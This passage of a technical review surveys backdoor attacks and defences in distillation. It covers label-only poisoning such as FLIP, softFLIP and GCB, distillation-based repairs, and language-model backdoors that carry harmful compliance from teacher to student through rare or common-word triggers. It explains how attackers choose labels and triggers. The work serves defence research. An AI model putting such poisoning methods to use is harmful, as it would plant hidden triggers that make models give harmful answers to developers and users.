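The CIFAR-10 experiments used a single pair of classes and a fixed white patch, so the attack could be weaker in other settings. Ma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, checking where images come from and rejecting any whose predicted class changes under small transformations. The teacher's confidence is a poor filter, because the most effective poisoned images were ones it confidently mislabelled.

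### Distillation as a repair

If distilling on clean images does not pass the backdoor to the student, distillation can also be used to repair a backdoored model. Three methods do this, but they differ in what the student learns from and how it is initialized.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, copy the poisoned model to make the student, then reset about 20% of the student's weights to random values. They reset 1% of the weights in the earliest layers and up to 27% in the later ones, because early layers hold general features that are hard to relearn from a small dataset. The student then trains on the poisoned model's soft labels for 2,500 clean images. Nobody has to label these images, so the method is cheaper than most repairs.

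In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) use distillation to repair backdoored encoders. An encoder turns an image into a list of features without naming a class, and other developers train classifiers on those features. In the BadEncoder attack, the attacker makes the features of any image containing the trigger resemble those of the target class, so every classifier built on the encoder for that task inherits the backdoor. Han and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the encoder on clean images and use it as the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image each layer responds most strongly. They recommend using a new network as the student, after a brief "warm-up" in which it trains on the clean images.

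Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, assume that the defender has a poisoned dataset and a small clean one. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on the poisoned dataset as usual. This original model learns the backdoor.
2. For each training image, take the original model's class probabilities, remove the class that the dataset gives as the label, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Train a follow-up model to match these probabilities.
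3. Train both models on the clean dataset with its correct labels. At the same time, the follow-up model learns to match the original's class probabilities, while the original learns to match the follow-up's internal features. Keep the follow-up model.

Step 2 relies on the fact that poisoned models often rank the correct class just below the planted label. Suppose the original model gives a patched truck a 95% chance of being a deer, 4% a truck, 0.8% an automobile and 0.2% a frog. Removing "deer", the planted label, and rescaling the rest gives 80% "truck", 16% "automobile" and 4% "frog". In one of Huo and Wolter's tests, the correct class was among the top two for more than 80% of triggered images. Razmi and colleagues used the same pattern to explain why sharper predictions lowered the ASR under LP-2ST.

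The same step removes the correct class from the label of every clean image. The follow-up model remains accurate because its training penalty compares only the other classes and does not directly change the score for the removed one. Huo and Wolter also describe this step as continued training, which suggests that the follow-up model starts with what the original learned.

The table gives average results before and after each repair. The encoder results cover classifiers for three other tasks. The BASSL attack poisons only an encoder's training images.

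| Method and test | Source of the labels | Clean data | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Poisoned model's soft labels | 2,500 unlabelled images | 92.7% → 91.6% | 97.2% → 3.7% |
| Same method, traffic signs | Poisoned model's soft labels | 2,500 unlabelled images | 97.9% → 97.1% | 97.5% → 0.5% |
| Han and colleagues, BadEncoder | Attention maps of a fine-tuned copy | 5% of the encoder's training images | 75.9% → 68.8% | 99.2% → 15.3% |
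| Same method, BASSL | Attention maps of a fine-tuned copy | 5% of the encoder's training images | 72.8% → 70.2% | 62.0% → 8.9% |
| Huo and Wolter, CIFAR-10 | Soft labels without the given class, then correct labels and soft labels | 5% of the training set, labelled | 91.1% → 88.0% | 94.4% → 3.3% |
| Same method, traffic signs | As above | 5%, labelled | 97.0% → 96.6% | 77.8% → 3.8% |
| Same method, CIFAR-100 | As above | 5%, labelled | 71.6% → 66.3% | 83.9% → 3.9% |

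The rows come from different attacks and networks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, their method did better than ordinary fine-tuning, which had the correct labels but still left an average ASR of 21% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on traffic signs. Huo and Wolter's method had the lowest average ASR of the six defences they compared on CIFAR-10, although its accuracy was about a point below the best.

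A repaired model can have a low ASR and still misclassify triggered images. Huo and Wolter also measured how often the model assigns these images their true class. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 14% to 74%, but it reached only 44% for a trigger that imitates reflections in glass, which makes the picture itself harder to recognise.

Encoders were harder to repair. After distillation, the attack success rate (ASR) under BadEncoder was still 29% for classifiers of house numbers, compared with 5% for traffic signs. In a separate test, distillation lowered the ASR of a newer attack, BLTO, only from 52% to 41%. Han and colleagues think BLTO mixes the trigger's features with ordinary ones, which makes them hard to separate. The fall in ASR from 80.87% to 27.51% reported in the paper's abstract is misleading, because the starting figure averages two attacks and the final figure covers only BadEncoder.

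Pang and colleagues also replaced the CIFAR-10 images with pictures from outside the task. With 2,500 photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small everyday images, the average ASR was 15% and accuracy was 91%. The defence clearly failed against one attack, a blended noise trigger, which kept an ASR of 62%. When they used traffic signs instead, accuracy fell to 83%, and a trigger that slightly warps the image kept an ASR of 84%.

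A more varied collection of images from 1,000 ImageNet classes cut the average ASR to 10%. When Pang and colleagues fixed the number of images at 2,000, spreading them over more classes tended to lower the ASR. But adding more outside images sometimes raised the ASR for faint triggers. Pang and colleagues suspect that some internet photographs contain slight noise that resembles those triggers. This fits the explanation that Hong and colleagues give for patches of a single picture.

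A defender with several suspect models can also combine them, as PATE does. *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation* (Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh, 2025) averages the outputs of seven poisoned teachers and distils them in two stages on a small clean dataset. The resulting attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 2.6%.

### Noise, missing triggers or a fresh student

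A low ASR after distillation could have several explanations. The teacher's labels contain errors and uncertainty, the clean images contain no trigger, and the student often starts with some or all of its weights reset. Only the first would be evidence for noisy labels as a defence.

None of these experiments isolates label noise by adding random errors to a poisoned teacher's labels and keeping everything else the same. Two comparisons come close to that test. Pang and colleagues replaced the teacher's soft labels with its single most likely class, which removes the uncertainty. On clean CIFAR-10 images, hard labels gave an average ASR of 2.8% and accuracy of 90.5%, compared with 3.7% and 91.6% for soft labels. Soft labels therefore helped accuracy a little but did not account for the loss of the backdoor.

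The other comparison is the second step of Huo and Wolter's method, which changes the labels while the triggered images are still in the training set. On CIFAR-10, this step alone cut the average ASR from 94.4% to 78.3% and accuracy from 91.1% to 89.6%. The effect varied widely between attacks. The ASR fell only from 98% to 91% for a simple patch, but from almost 100% to 46% for the label-consistent attack, a clean-label method. The step always removes the given class rather than changing labels at random, so these results are weak evidence about randomised response. Most of the repair came later, when both models trained on clean images with correct labels.

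There is stronger evidence that the absence of the trigger matters. It is the simplest explanation for Jha and colleagues' result, and in Hong and colleagues' experiments the backdoor came back when artificial images replaced clean ones. But the single-picture patches contained no deliberate trigger and still transferred the watermark with an ASR of 100%. The images must also not activate the backdoor by accident, and they are less likely to do so if they resemble the teacher's ordinary training data.

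Training without the trigger is not enough to remove a backdoor the student already has. Fine-tuning on clean images also avoids the trigger, yet in tests by Pang and colleagues it left the label-consistent attack with an ASR of 97% on CIFAR-10. Their student trained on hard labels cut this to 1.9%. The teacher was more than 90% accurate, so its hard labels were mostly correct, and the main difference from fine-tuning was probably that some of the student's weights had been reset. Other training settings may also have differed, and their comparison of reset methods did not include a student with no weights reset. In that comparison, resetting about 20% of the weights left an average ASR below 4% whether the resets were mostly in early layers, mostly in late layers or evenly spread, but accuracy fell to 86% when they were mostly in early layers.

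Han and colleagues varied the student's starting point more directly. The next table shows average accuracy and ASR with the same fine-tuned teacher.

| Model | BadEncoder | BASSL |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned teacher, no distillation | 68.0%, 21.6% | 69.8%, 13.9% |
| Student that starts as the poisoned encoder | 69.5%, 27.5% | 70.7%, 9.3% |
| Student with random weights | 70.2%, 17.5% | 69.5%, 5.9% |
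| Student with random weights and a warm-up | 68.8%, 15.3% | 70.2%, 8.9% |

Both kinds of new student had a lower ASR than the student that started as the poisoned encoder, although the differences were small for BASSL. Fine-tuning the teacher accounted for most of the full method's reduction in ASR, for example 78 of the 84 points under BadEncoder. Han and colleagues prefer the warm-up because they averaged over four ways of preparing the teacher. With some of the other teachers, students that started from random weights learned very little, and one reached only 19% accuracy on traffic signs.

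Huo and Wolter found a similar dependence on the starting point. The follow-up model still had most of the backdoor when it began learning from the original on clean images. When the original did not learn in return, both accuracy and ASR stayed high, so imitating the poisoned teacher did not remove the backdoor.

A new student network can still learn the teacher's backdoor, as Hong and colleagues' students did from artificial images. The evidence best fits the view that distillation keeps the backdoor out only if the student starts without a working backdoor (or has enough of its weights reset to break it) and the images do not activate the teacher's backdoor.

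If both conditions hold, adding random noise to the teacher's labels would only reduce accuracy, because there is no backdoor signal to disrupt. Noise could help if the students' training set included some triggered images, because the teacher would label them "deer" just as if an attacker had planted the labels. Testing this would require training new students with a known number of triggered images and several values of ε. Students of a clean teacher would be needed for comparison, since some triggers cause errors without any backdoor.

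## Backdoors carried by labels alone

Training on clean images blocks the backdoor of an ordinary poisoned teacher, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses each label. In FLIP, an attack by Jha and colleagues, the attacker changes 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels and leaves every image untouched. A network trained on this data classified 99.4% of triggered trucks as "deer", while its clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 90.68%. FLIP is the hardest test for a defender who trusts the images and treats wrong labels as noise, because the images are clean but the wrong labels are not random.

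### How clean images can teach a trigger

The simplest label-only attack uses a feature that some training images already have. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of photographs taken on cloudy days. If an attacker labels all of them "deer", whatever they show, the model may learn to classify any cloudy photograph as a deer. The paper's own attack uses a subtle brightness pattern in one corner of the image. With 5% of CIFAR-10's labels changed, it succeeded on 90% of test images that already had the pattern and on 48% of those that the attacker altered to add it.

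FLIP works with a trigger that no training image contains, such as a faint wave pattern. Labelling a truck "deer" strengthens the link between "deer" and all the features of that particular truck. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network's features are fixed and φ(x) is the list of features for image x. If an attacker relabels a set S of trucks as "deer", one training step raises the "deer" score of a new image z by an amount proportional to

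sum of φ(x) · φ(z) over all x in S.

For a random set of trucks, this sum is about the same whether or not z has the trigger. But an attacker can choose trucks whose small peculiarities line up with the trigger's effect on the features. Each truck adds very little, but together they can raise the "deer" score much more for images with the trigger than for images without it.

FLIP uses a conventionally backdoored model as a guide and searches for labels on clean images that would change the weights in a similar way. The chosen images need not look like the trigger. When Jha and colleagues instead relabelled the 1,000 trucks whose pixels best matched the wave pattern, the attack success rate was only 17.9%.

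The wrong labels are also spread across more than one class. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, examined a set of 1,500 FLIP labels for the truck-to-deer attack. Of these, 1,297 were on truck images and 1,209 were "deer".

### Chosen errors and random errors

Jha and colleagues compared FLIP with relabelling randomly chosen trucks as "deer". The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR.

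| Labels changed | FLIP | Random trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 92.3%, 12.4% | – |
| 300 | 92.1%, 54.9% | – |
| 500 | 91.7%, 87.2% | 91.7%, 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.7%, 99.4% | 91.0%, 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.9%, 99.8% | 90.0%, 23.0% |
| 5,000 | – | 83.0%, 94.9% |

The random changes probably did not create a backdoor. With 1,000 of them, the model misclassified about 143 more of the 10,000 test images than a model trained on correct labels. It also classified 162 of the 1,000 triggered test trucks as "deer". If most of the extra errors were trucks mistaken for deer, they would explain nearly all of the ASR without the trigger having any effect. The other rows fit this pattern, including the last, where every truck in the training set has the label "deer". FLIP caused only about 170 extra errors on ordinary images but made the model misclassify 994 triggered trucks.

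Overall accuracy understates FLIP's damage. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that FLIP lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average but by 13.3 points in the class under attack. A defender with a trustworthy test set could notice this by checking each class separately.

FLIP's success also depends on the trigger and on how much of the training data the attacker has seen. With 1,000 changed labels, a patch in each corner reached an ASR of 99.5%, while a trigger of three altered pixels reached only 21%. The wave pattern's ASR fell to 62.5% when the attacker had seen only 40% of the training images, and to 15.7% when the attacker had seen 20%. A single crowd worker who labels a small part of a dataset would therefore find the attack difficult.

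The two papers report different results for how well FLIP transfers to other networks. Jha and colleagues measured an ASR of 40% when they designed 1,500 labels for a small network and used them to train the last layer of a large pre-trained one. Xu and colleagues measured only 3.4% on a similar large network, but their version had to work on images from every class. Razmi and colleagues also trained only the last layers of a pre-trained network in their CIFAR-10 tests of label DP, so FLIP might have been fairly weak there even without a defence.

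An attacker who can also choose the trigger needs far fewer labels. Xu and colleagues' GCB attack finds a natural variation in the training images, usually in colour, and uses it as the trigger. On CIFAR-10 it reached an ASR of 100% with about 450 changed labels and 98.5% with about 45.

### Soft labels and distillation

Soft labels give an attacker more freedom than single classes do. Jha and colleagues used this freedom in softFLIP, which mixes the attacker's soft label for each image with the true one:

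label = α × true label + (1 − α) × attacker's soft label

Students trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with these labels gave the following results for the wave trigger:

| Weight on the true label (α) | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 93.7% | 86.1% |
| 90% | 93.9% | 33.6% |

The same kind of network reached 94.1% accuracy when trained on correct labels. An attacker could therefore leave 80% of every label's weight on the true class, lower the student's accuracy by less than half a point, and still plant a working backdoor.

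This result weakens the case that distilling on clean images is safe. Unlike an ordinary poisoned teacher, softFLIP tailors the labels to the exact images that the student will train on. Jha and colleagues assigned these labels directly, without building a teacher network to produce them. The result therefore applies most clearly to a remote labelling service, which receives each image before labelling it. An attacker who supplies a downloadable teacher would have to predict which images the defender will use.

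Keeping only the teacher's most likely class would defeat the version with α = 80%, because that class is always the true one. The attacker could respond by lowering α until some of the top classes were wrong, which would make the attack similar to FLIP. In tests by Pang and colleagues, using hard labels lowered the student's accuracy by only about one point, so this could be a precaution with little downside.

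### What label differential privacy promises

FLIP changes only labels, so the label DP guarantee applies in full, but it changes too many for the guarantee to help. A model trained on correct labels had an ASR of 0.1% for the wave trigger. Under the group-privacy bound, guaranteeing that 1,000 changed labels could not raise this above 10% requires an ε of at most 0.0046. At that ε, randomised response leaves almost no information in the labels. SoftFLIP would require an even smaller ε because it can alter all 50,000 labels.

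The voting method of Levine and Feizi comes closer to a useful guarantee, since it protected the median CIFAR-10 prediction against 392 changed labels. FLIP reached an ASR of 55% with 300 changed labels, and the vote could provably protect many images from an attack of that size. However, the median guarantee does not cover 1,000 changes, and Levine and Feizi tested ordinary images. Votes on triggered images might be closer, which would weaken the guarantee.

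Label DP might work better in practice than the bound suggests. At ε = 1, plain randomised response would keep about 232 of FLIP's 1,000 chosen labels and add about 38,000 random errors among the other labels. The unpoisoned labels would be changed at the same rate on average, but FLIP relies on many small contributions aligning, so random variation might disrupt it more easily than an attack that uses a conspicuous patch.

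Two-stage training could have a further advantage because FLIP's images contain no trigger. Even a backdoored first-stage model might classify a relabelled truck correctly, restoring its label instead of reinforcing the planted one. These are only predictions, as there seems to be no published test of label DP against FLIP or any other label-only backdoor.

### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

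The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested five training methods that they expected to tolerate wrong labels. They ran them against GCB and a version of FLIP with an optimised trigger and 3% of the labels changed. The first two results columns give accuracy and then ASR for FLIP, and the last two give ASR for GCB.

| Training method | FLIP, CIFAR-10 | FLIP, CIFAR-100 | GCB, CIFAR-10 | GCB, CIFAR-100 |
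|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5%, 78.2% | 67.1%, 64.9% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Self-paced learning | 84.5%, 9.4% | 56.1%, 48.8% | 100% | 78.2% |
| Perturbation-robust learning | 88.5%, 82.8% | 66.2%, 47.9% | 100% | 87.6% |
| Bootstrap | 92.2%, 14.3% | 59.9%, 94.4% | 100% | 93.9% |
| DivideMix | 89.1%, 24.4% | 65.4%, 64.5% | 100% | 86.7% |
| MentorMix | 89.7%, 35.6% | 63.9%, 80.3% | 100% | 92.7% |

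Four of the methods weakened FLIP considerably on CIFAR-10, but none did so reliably on CIFAR-100. Bootstrap is the most relevant to label DP because, like ALIBI, it mixes the given label with the model's own prediction. It cut FLIP's ASR from 78% to 14% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 65% to 94% on CIFAR-100, so this mixing can either weaken or strengthen a label-only backdoor.

Xu and colleagues suggest that these methods fail against GCB because they rely on label errors being random, whereas the model learns a consistent false rule from GCB's wrong labels. This distinction is much older than FLIP. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes work from 2011 in which carefully chosen label changes harmed even classifiers trained to be robust.

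Defences that used information beyond the poisoned labels did better. On CIFAR-100, a method whose first stage learns from images alone cut GCB's ASR from 96.7% to 1.3%, although accuracy fell from 70% to 62%. Another, which uses the pre-trained network CLIP to separate suspicious examples, cut the ASR to zero with 68.6% accuracy. Xu and colleagues used a specialised form of fine-tuning on 2,500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, which cut the ASR to 0.5% for ordinary FLIP and 1.8% for GCB, with accuracy of about 93% in both cases.

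### Checking labels before training

A defender can also look for wrong labels and delete or correct them before training the final model. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) relabelled suspicious examples to protect linear classifiers. Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE, which trains a network on the suspect data, estimates how each class's features normally vary, and deletes the images that stand out. Against 1,000 FLIP labels, it cut the ASR to 1.3% and left accuracy at 92.1%. Two simpler filters left the ASR above 96%.

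Dey and Islam asked whether such checks depend more on the test they apply or on the features they examine. They changed 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels with FLIP and gave each image a suspicion score:

score = share of the image's 20 nearest neighbours that carry a different label

If 18 of a relabelled truck's 20 neighbours have the label "truck", its score is 0.9. The neighbours depend on the features used to compare images, so Dey and Islam kept the test the same and changed only the features. They measured AUROC, the chance that a changed label scores higher than a correct one (0.5 means guessing). For an attack that made dogs look like cats to the model, the results were:

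| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, which never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Network trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The first and third networks had the same design and training recipe, so the poisoned labels must account for the difference. As a network learns to classify certain dogs as cats, it moves their features closer to those of real cats, so their neighbours' labels match the wrong label. The third network is only a control, since a defender with all the correct labels would not need to check them.

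Dey and Islam's result suggests that defences are at risk when they judge labels with a model trained on those same labels. ALIBI is the most exposed, because its model learns from the labels it corrects. LP-2ST is less exposed, because its first-stage model learns only from other labels, though some of those are poisoned too. XMix and the image-based priors of Ghazi and colleagues start from features learned without labels. The result supports that approach, but Dey and Islam did not test any of these methods.

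### What deletion achieved

Finding wrong labels is useful only if the retrained model is safer. Dey and Islam got their best results from a second check, which compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average features of every class and flags the image if a class other than its label fits better. The table gives the accuracy and ASR of models retrained after each defence.

| Defence | Images deleted | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
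|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.5%, 99.7% | 89.3%, 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9%, 1.0% | 89.1%, 51.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | About 2,900 | 92.0%, 8.6% | 90.5%, 53.6% |
| Class averages, DINOv2 | About 2,900 | 92.2%, 0.2% | 91.9%, 24.3% |

The class-average check removed the truck-to-deer backdoor and restored most of the lost accuracy. It also deleted far fewer images than SPECTRE, which had to remove 20% of every class. The dog-to-cat backdoor partly survived, with an ASR of about 24%. A model trained on correct labels mistakes 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats, so the attack caused about 18 points of that ASR. The ASR was also about 24% for two other pairs of similar classes.

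Dey and Islam explain the difference by counting the images an attacker could relabel without most of their neighbours disagreeing with the new label. They found none for truck to deer and 265 for dog to cat. They attacked only one pair with a count of zero, so the evidence that such a count predicts complete protection is weak. For the other pairs, the count did not predict how much of the attack would survive.

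A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model either. In the dog-to-cat test, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average check (0.959 against 0.951), but the model retrained after it had an ASR of 67%, compared with 26% for the class-average check. AUROC measures how well a method ranks all the images, while only the most suspicious ones are deleted.

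An attacker who knows the check can avoid it. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose labels that the class-average check would not flag, that check found only 1.4% of them, while the nearest-neighbour check found 58.5%. But avoiding detection made the attack much weaker. The ASR was between 14% and 24% after either check deleted 5% of the data, and only four or five points higher without deletion. A stronger attacker could probably do better, since this one could choose which labels to change but not their new values.

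If a defender runs such a check on the true labels before applying label DP, one person's label can affect which other images get deleted, so randomising the remaining labels no longer gives the stated ε by itself. Running the check after randomisation preserves the guarantee, but at ε = 1 more than three-quarters of the labels are wrong. Comparing an image with 20 neighbours would then reveal little, though class averages over thousands of images might still be informative.

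All the retraining results come from CIFAR-10, one network design, one wave trigger and 1,500 changed labels. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, not relabelling or noise-tolerant training, and they did not test softFLIP. DINOv2 also suits CIFAR-10 unusually well. Without further training, it can classify the images with 96.3% accuracy by comparing them with their neighbours. Medical scans or satellite images may not form such clear groups, and the check might miss many more of the changed labels.

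## Language models taught by a poisoned teacher

An image teacher gives each picture one label, while a teacher of language models labels every step of a text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An answer of 100 tokens therefore comes with 100 soft labels. Developers use three main methods:

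- Text-only distillation: the teacher writes an answer to each prompt, and the student trains on the text alone.
- Soft-label distillation: the teacher writes the answer, and the student also matches the teacher's probabilities at every token.
- On-policy distillation: the student writes the answer, and the teacher scores each token of it.

The on-policy method corrects the mistakes that the student actually makes. For each prompt x and each answer y that the student writes, training minimises

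(1/length of y) × sum over the tokens of y of KL(student's next-token probabilities ‖ teacher's next-token probabilities).

With any of these methods, the fate of a backdoor depends heavily on whether the trigger appears in the prompts.

### Clean prompts and rare triggers

A student of one poisoned image teacher had an ASR of only 0.20% after distillation on clean images. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found similarly low ASRs in language models. They distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2, which answered harmful requests when a trigger was present, into clean Llama 2 models. The distillation used soft labels and Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The strongest backdoor's ASR fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student, and no student's ASR exceeded 5.7%. The other five teachers had ASRs of only 10% to 37%, so their results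 are less convincing evidence.

Most of these triggers were strings that almost never occur in Alpaca. De Muri and colleagues then made a trigger from several common words that seldom appear together. The teacher behaves normally unless all the words are present, but any one of them slightly raises the probability of the attacker's output. Many ordinary prompts contain one of the words, so the student can learn the link between the words and that output from these small shifts.

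With Llama 2 as both teacher and student, this kind of trigger had an ASR of 25.3% for a backdoor that produces harmful answers and 62.8% for one that switches the reply to French. Without the trigger, the students gave harmful answers 5.1% of the time and replied in French 1.9% of the time. The backdoor transferred more strongly as De Muri and colleagues increased the share of prompts containing at least one trigger word. The attacker has to guess which words will be common in the defender's prompts, but triggers chosen for one English dataset often worked on others.

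Like softFLIP, this attack hides its signal in the soft labels of clean inputs. A defender who searches the prompts for a strange word or the full trigger would find neither. Training on the teacher's text alone should remove much of the signal, because the text looks normal, but De Muri and colleagues tested only soft labels.

### A few triggered prompts under on-policy distillation

Fu and colleagues studied a defender whose prompts contain the trigger a few times. In one of their examples, a prompt mentions an article about an orchid and then asks the model to choose an animal for a community project. The poisoned teacher chooses the owl, but it chooses another animal if the article is about a flower instead. Under on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies only its next-token probabilities at each step.

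Their main experiments used a more serious backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests. All the teachers had an ASR of at least 85%. The next table compares distillation methods when 2% of the prompts, or about 190 of 9,600, contained the trigger. Teacher and student were both three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The false trigger rate is the share of harmful requests without the trigger that the student still answered.

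| Method | Who writes the answers | ASR | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Student | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Soft labels | Teacher | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Soft labels with the on-policy penalty | Teacher | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| Text only | Teacher | 56.7% | 6.7% |

The third row uses the same penalty as the first but keeps the teacher's fixed answers, so the extra transfer seems to come from letting the student write the answers. The difference between soft labels and text alone is much smaller, only five points, which is within the spread between runs. Discarding the teacher's probabilities is therefore a weak defence once triggered prompts are in the data.

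When 0.5% of prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, on-policy distillation gave an ASR of 31.7% to 71.7% across four teacher-student pairs, the largest of which had a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an eight-billion-parameter student. Fifty prompts is fewer than the 250 documents that can backdoor a language model during pre-training, although here the teacher supplies a fresh signal at every token. Other backdoors also spread when 2% of prompts contained the trigger. One that reversed the sentiment of film reviews had an ASR above 90% in every pair, and one that made the model talk like a pirate reached 69% to 77%.

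A student could conceivably generate a harmful answer by chance, which the teacher would then reinforce. Fu and colleagues tested this by removing all of the student's harmful answers before the teacher scored them. The ASR still rose with the number of triggered prompts in much the same way.

The formula for the training update explains how harmless answers can transmit a backdoor. For each token v, let δ(v) be the logarithm of the teacher's probability with the trigger divided by its probability without it. Compared with the clean prompt, the trigger changes the push on the student's score for v by an amount proportional to

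student's probability of v × (δ(v) − average δ, weighted by the student's probabilities).

Suppose the student gives "fox" 90% and "owl" 10%, and the teacher normally agrees when the prompt mentions a flower. If the word "orchid" reverses the teacher's probabilities, the formula gives a push of 0.40 towards "owl" and an equal push away from "fox". This happens even if the student does not write "owl", because the teacher scores every possible next token.

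### What the triggered prompts teach by themselves

Some of a student's backdoor may come from the poisoned dataset rather than the teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) separated the two sources by training extra students without a teacher. The trigger was a meaningless two-letter string, and the attacker's intended output was a fixed refusal. Of the 3,000 prompts, 150 carried the trigger. The students without a teacher trained on human answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones.

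Sumit and colleagues scored each model by its selectivity, which is the refusal rate with the exact trigger minus the average refusal rate with six other two-letter strings. A score near 1 means the backdoor is precise, and a score near 0 means the model refuses about as often with the trigger as with the other strings.

| Student | Trigger position | Distilled | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | End of prompt | 0.91 | 0.89 |
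| Gemma, 1 billion | End of prompt | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | End of prompt | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, 1 billion | Random | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | Random | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Random | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned a trigger at the end of the prompt almost as well without a poisoned teacher. A defender who checks only the teacher would miss an attacker who can write both prompts and answers. The Qwen student did need its teacher, but most of the effect came from the teacher's text. Its attack success rate was about 10% without a teacher, 62% with the teacher's text alone and 95% with soft labels as well.

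The triggered prompts had the same refusal in both cases, so the difference between 10% and 62% comes from the clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small student finds a related model's style easier to fit than human writing, which leaves it more capacity for the few poisoned examples. They did not test this by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style.

Removing all the triggered prompts brought selectivity to within 0.004 of zero in every model family, in line with the results on rare triggers above. Reducing their number also helped, since 60 triggered prompts were too few for the Qwen student to learn a trigger placed at the end of the prompt.

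A defender who tests the trigger in the wrong position can measure a low ASR on a model that is still backdoored. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a prompt often responded to it in the middle as well, but their students responded to it only 10% to 14% of the time in the middle, compared with 85% to 88% at the end.

### Scrambling the teacher's signal

Fu and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing noisy labels against a poisoned language teacher. They paired each triggered prompt with a clean version, as in the orchid and flower example, and recorded the teacher's log-probabilities for both. They split these into a shared part M, which is the average of the two, and a part Δ, which is half the difference between them. The log-probabilities are M + Δ for the clean prompt and M − Δ for the triggered one.

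In one test, the student received M for both prompts. It showed the triggered behaviour much less often, and the gap between the ASR and the false trigger rate fell to nearly zero. In the other test, Fu and colleagues kept the two signals different but swapped them in half the pairs. The gap shrank again, and in some settings it reversed, so that the student showed the behaviour more often without the trigger than with it.

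Swapping half the pairs resembles randomised response with two possible labels and ε = 0, the strongest noise possible. The trigger then carries no information about which signal the student will receive. Setting ε = 1 would swap 27% of the pairs and leave about 46% of the original difference on average. Fu and colleagues did not test intermediate amounts, so the experiment gives little indication of how much noise a defender would need.

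The swap also gives some clean prompts the signal meant for triggered ones, so it can narrow the gap by making the model misbehave on ordinary requests. Averaging reduces this problem but still passes part of the harmful signal to both prompts.

Neither test is a usable defence, because both require matched prompts with and without the trigger. A defender who could produce those pairs would already know the trigger and could delete the prompts that contain it.

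### Comparing original and reworded prompts

Fu and colleagues' practical defence, Difference Gated Distillation, approximates the missing pairs:

1. Find uncommon words in the prompt, which might be triggers.
2. Replace them with synonyms, using another language model to propose the changes and check that the meaning is the same.
3. Let the student answer the original prompt.
4. At each token, compare the teacher's probabilities under the original and the reworded prompt.
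5. If they differ by more than a threshold, train the student on the probabilities from the reworded prompt. Otherwise, keep the originals.

Replacing "orchid" with "flower" stops the teacher from favouring the owl, and the large difference reveals the problem even if the defender doesn't know that "orchid" is a trigger. The next table gives results for the harmful-request backdoor with 2% of prompts triggered. ONION deletes words that make a sentence less natural, and fine-mixing combines the backdoored weights with those of a clean model.

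| Defence | ASR | False trigger rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Difference Gated Distillation | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 points |
| ONION | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.2 points |
| Fine-mixing | 40.8% | 23.3% | 17.5 points |
| Fine-pruning | 50.8% | 25.0% | 25.8 points |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 55.0% | 31.7% | 23.3 points |

ONION narrowed the gap slightly more, but its student answered over a fifth of harmful requests without any trigger. ONION looks like the better defence if only the gap is measured, even though its student gave more harmful answers both with and without the trigger.

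Lowering the threshold weakens the backdoor further but also reduces the student's ordinary ability. At the chosen value of 0.0025, the student scored 71.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Lowering the threshold to zero cut the ASR to 6.7% but cut the IFEval score to 55.7%. Raising it to 0.02 brought the IFEval score up to 78.1% but increased the ASR to 40.0%. Fu and colleagues do not give the undefended student's score, so the full loss in IFEval score at 0.0025 is unclear, but it is probably at least seven points.

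The defence also assumes that the trigger is an uncommon word with a harmless synonym. It skips common words, so it would probably miss the triggers that De Muri and colleagues built from them. Fu and colleagues compared the defences on only one pair of models and one kind of backdoor.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

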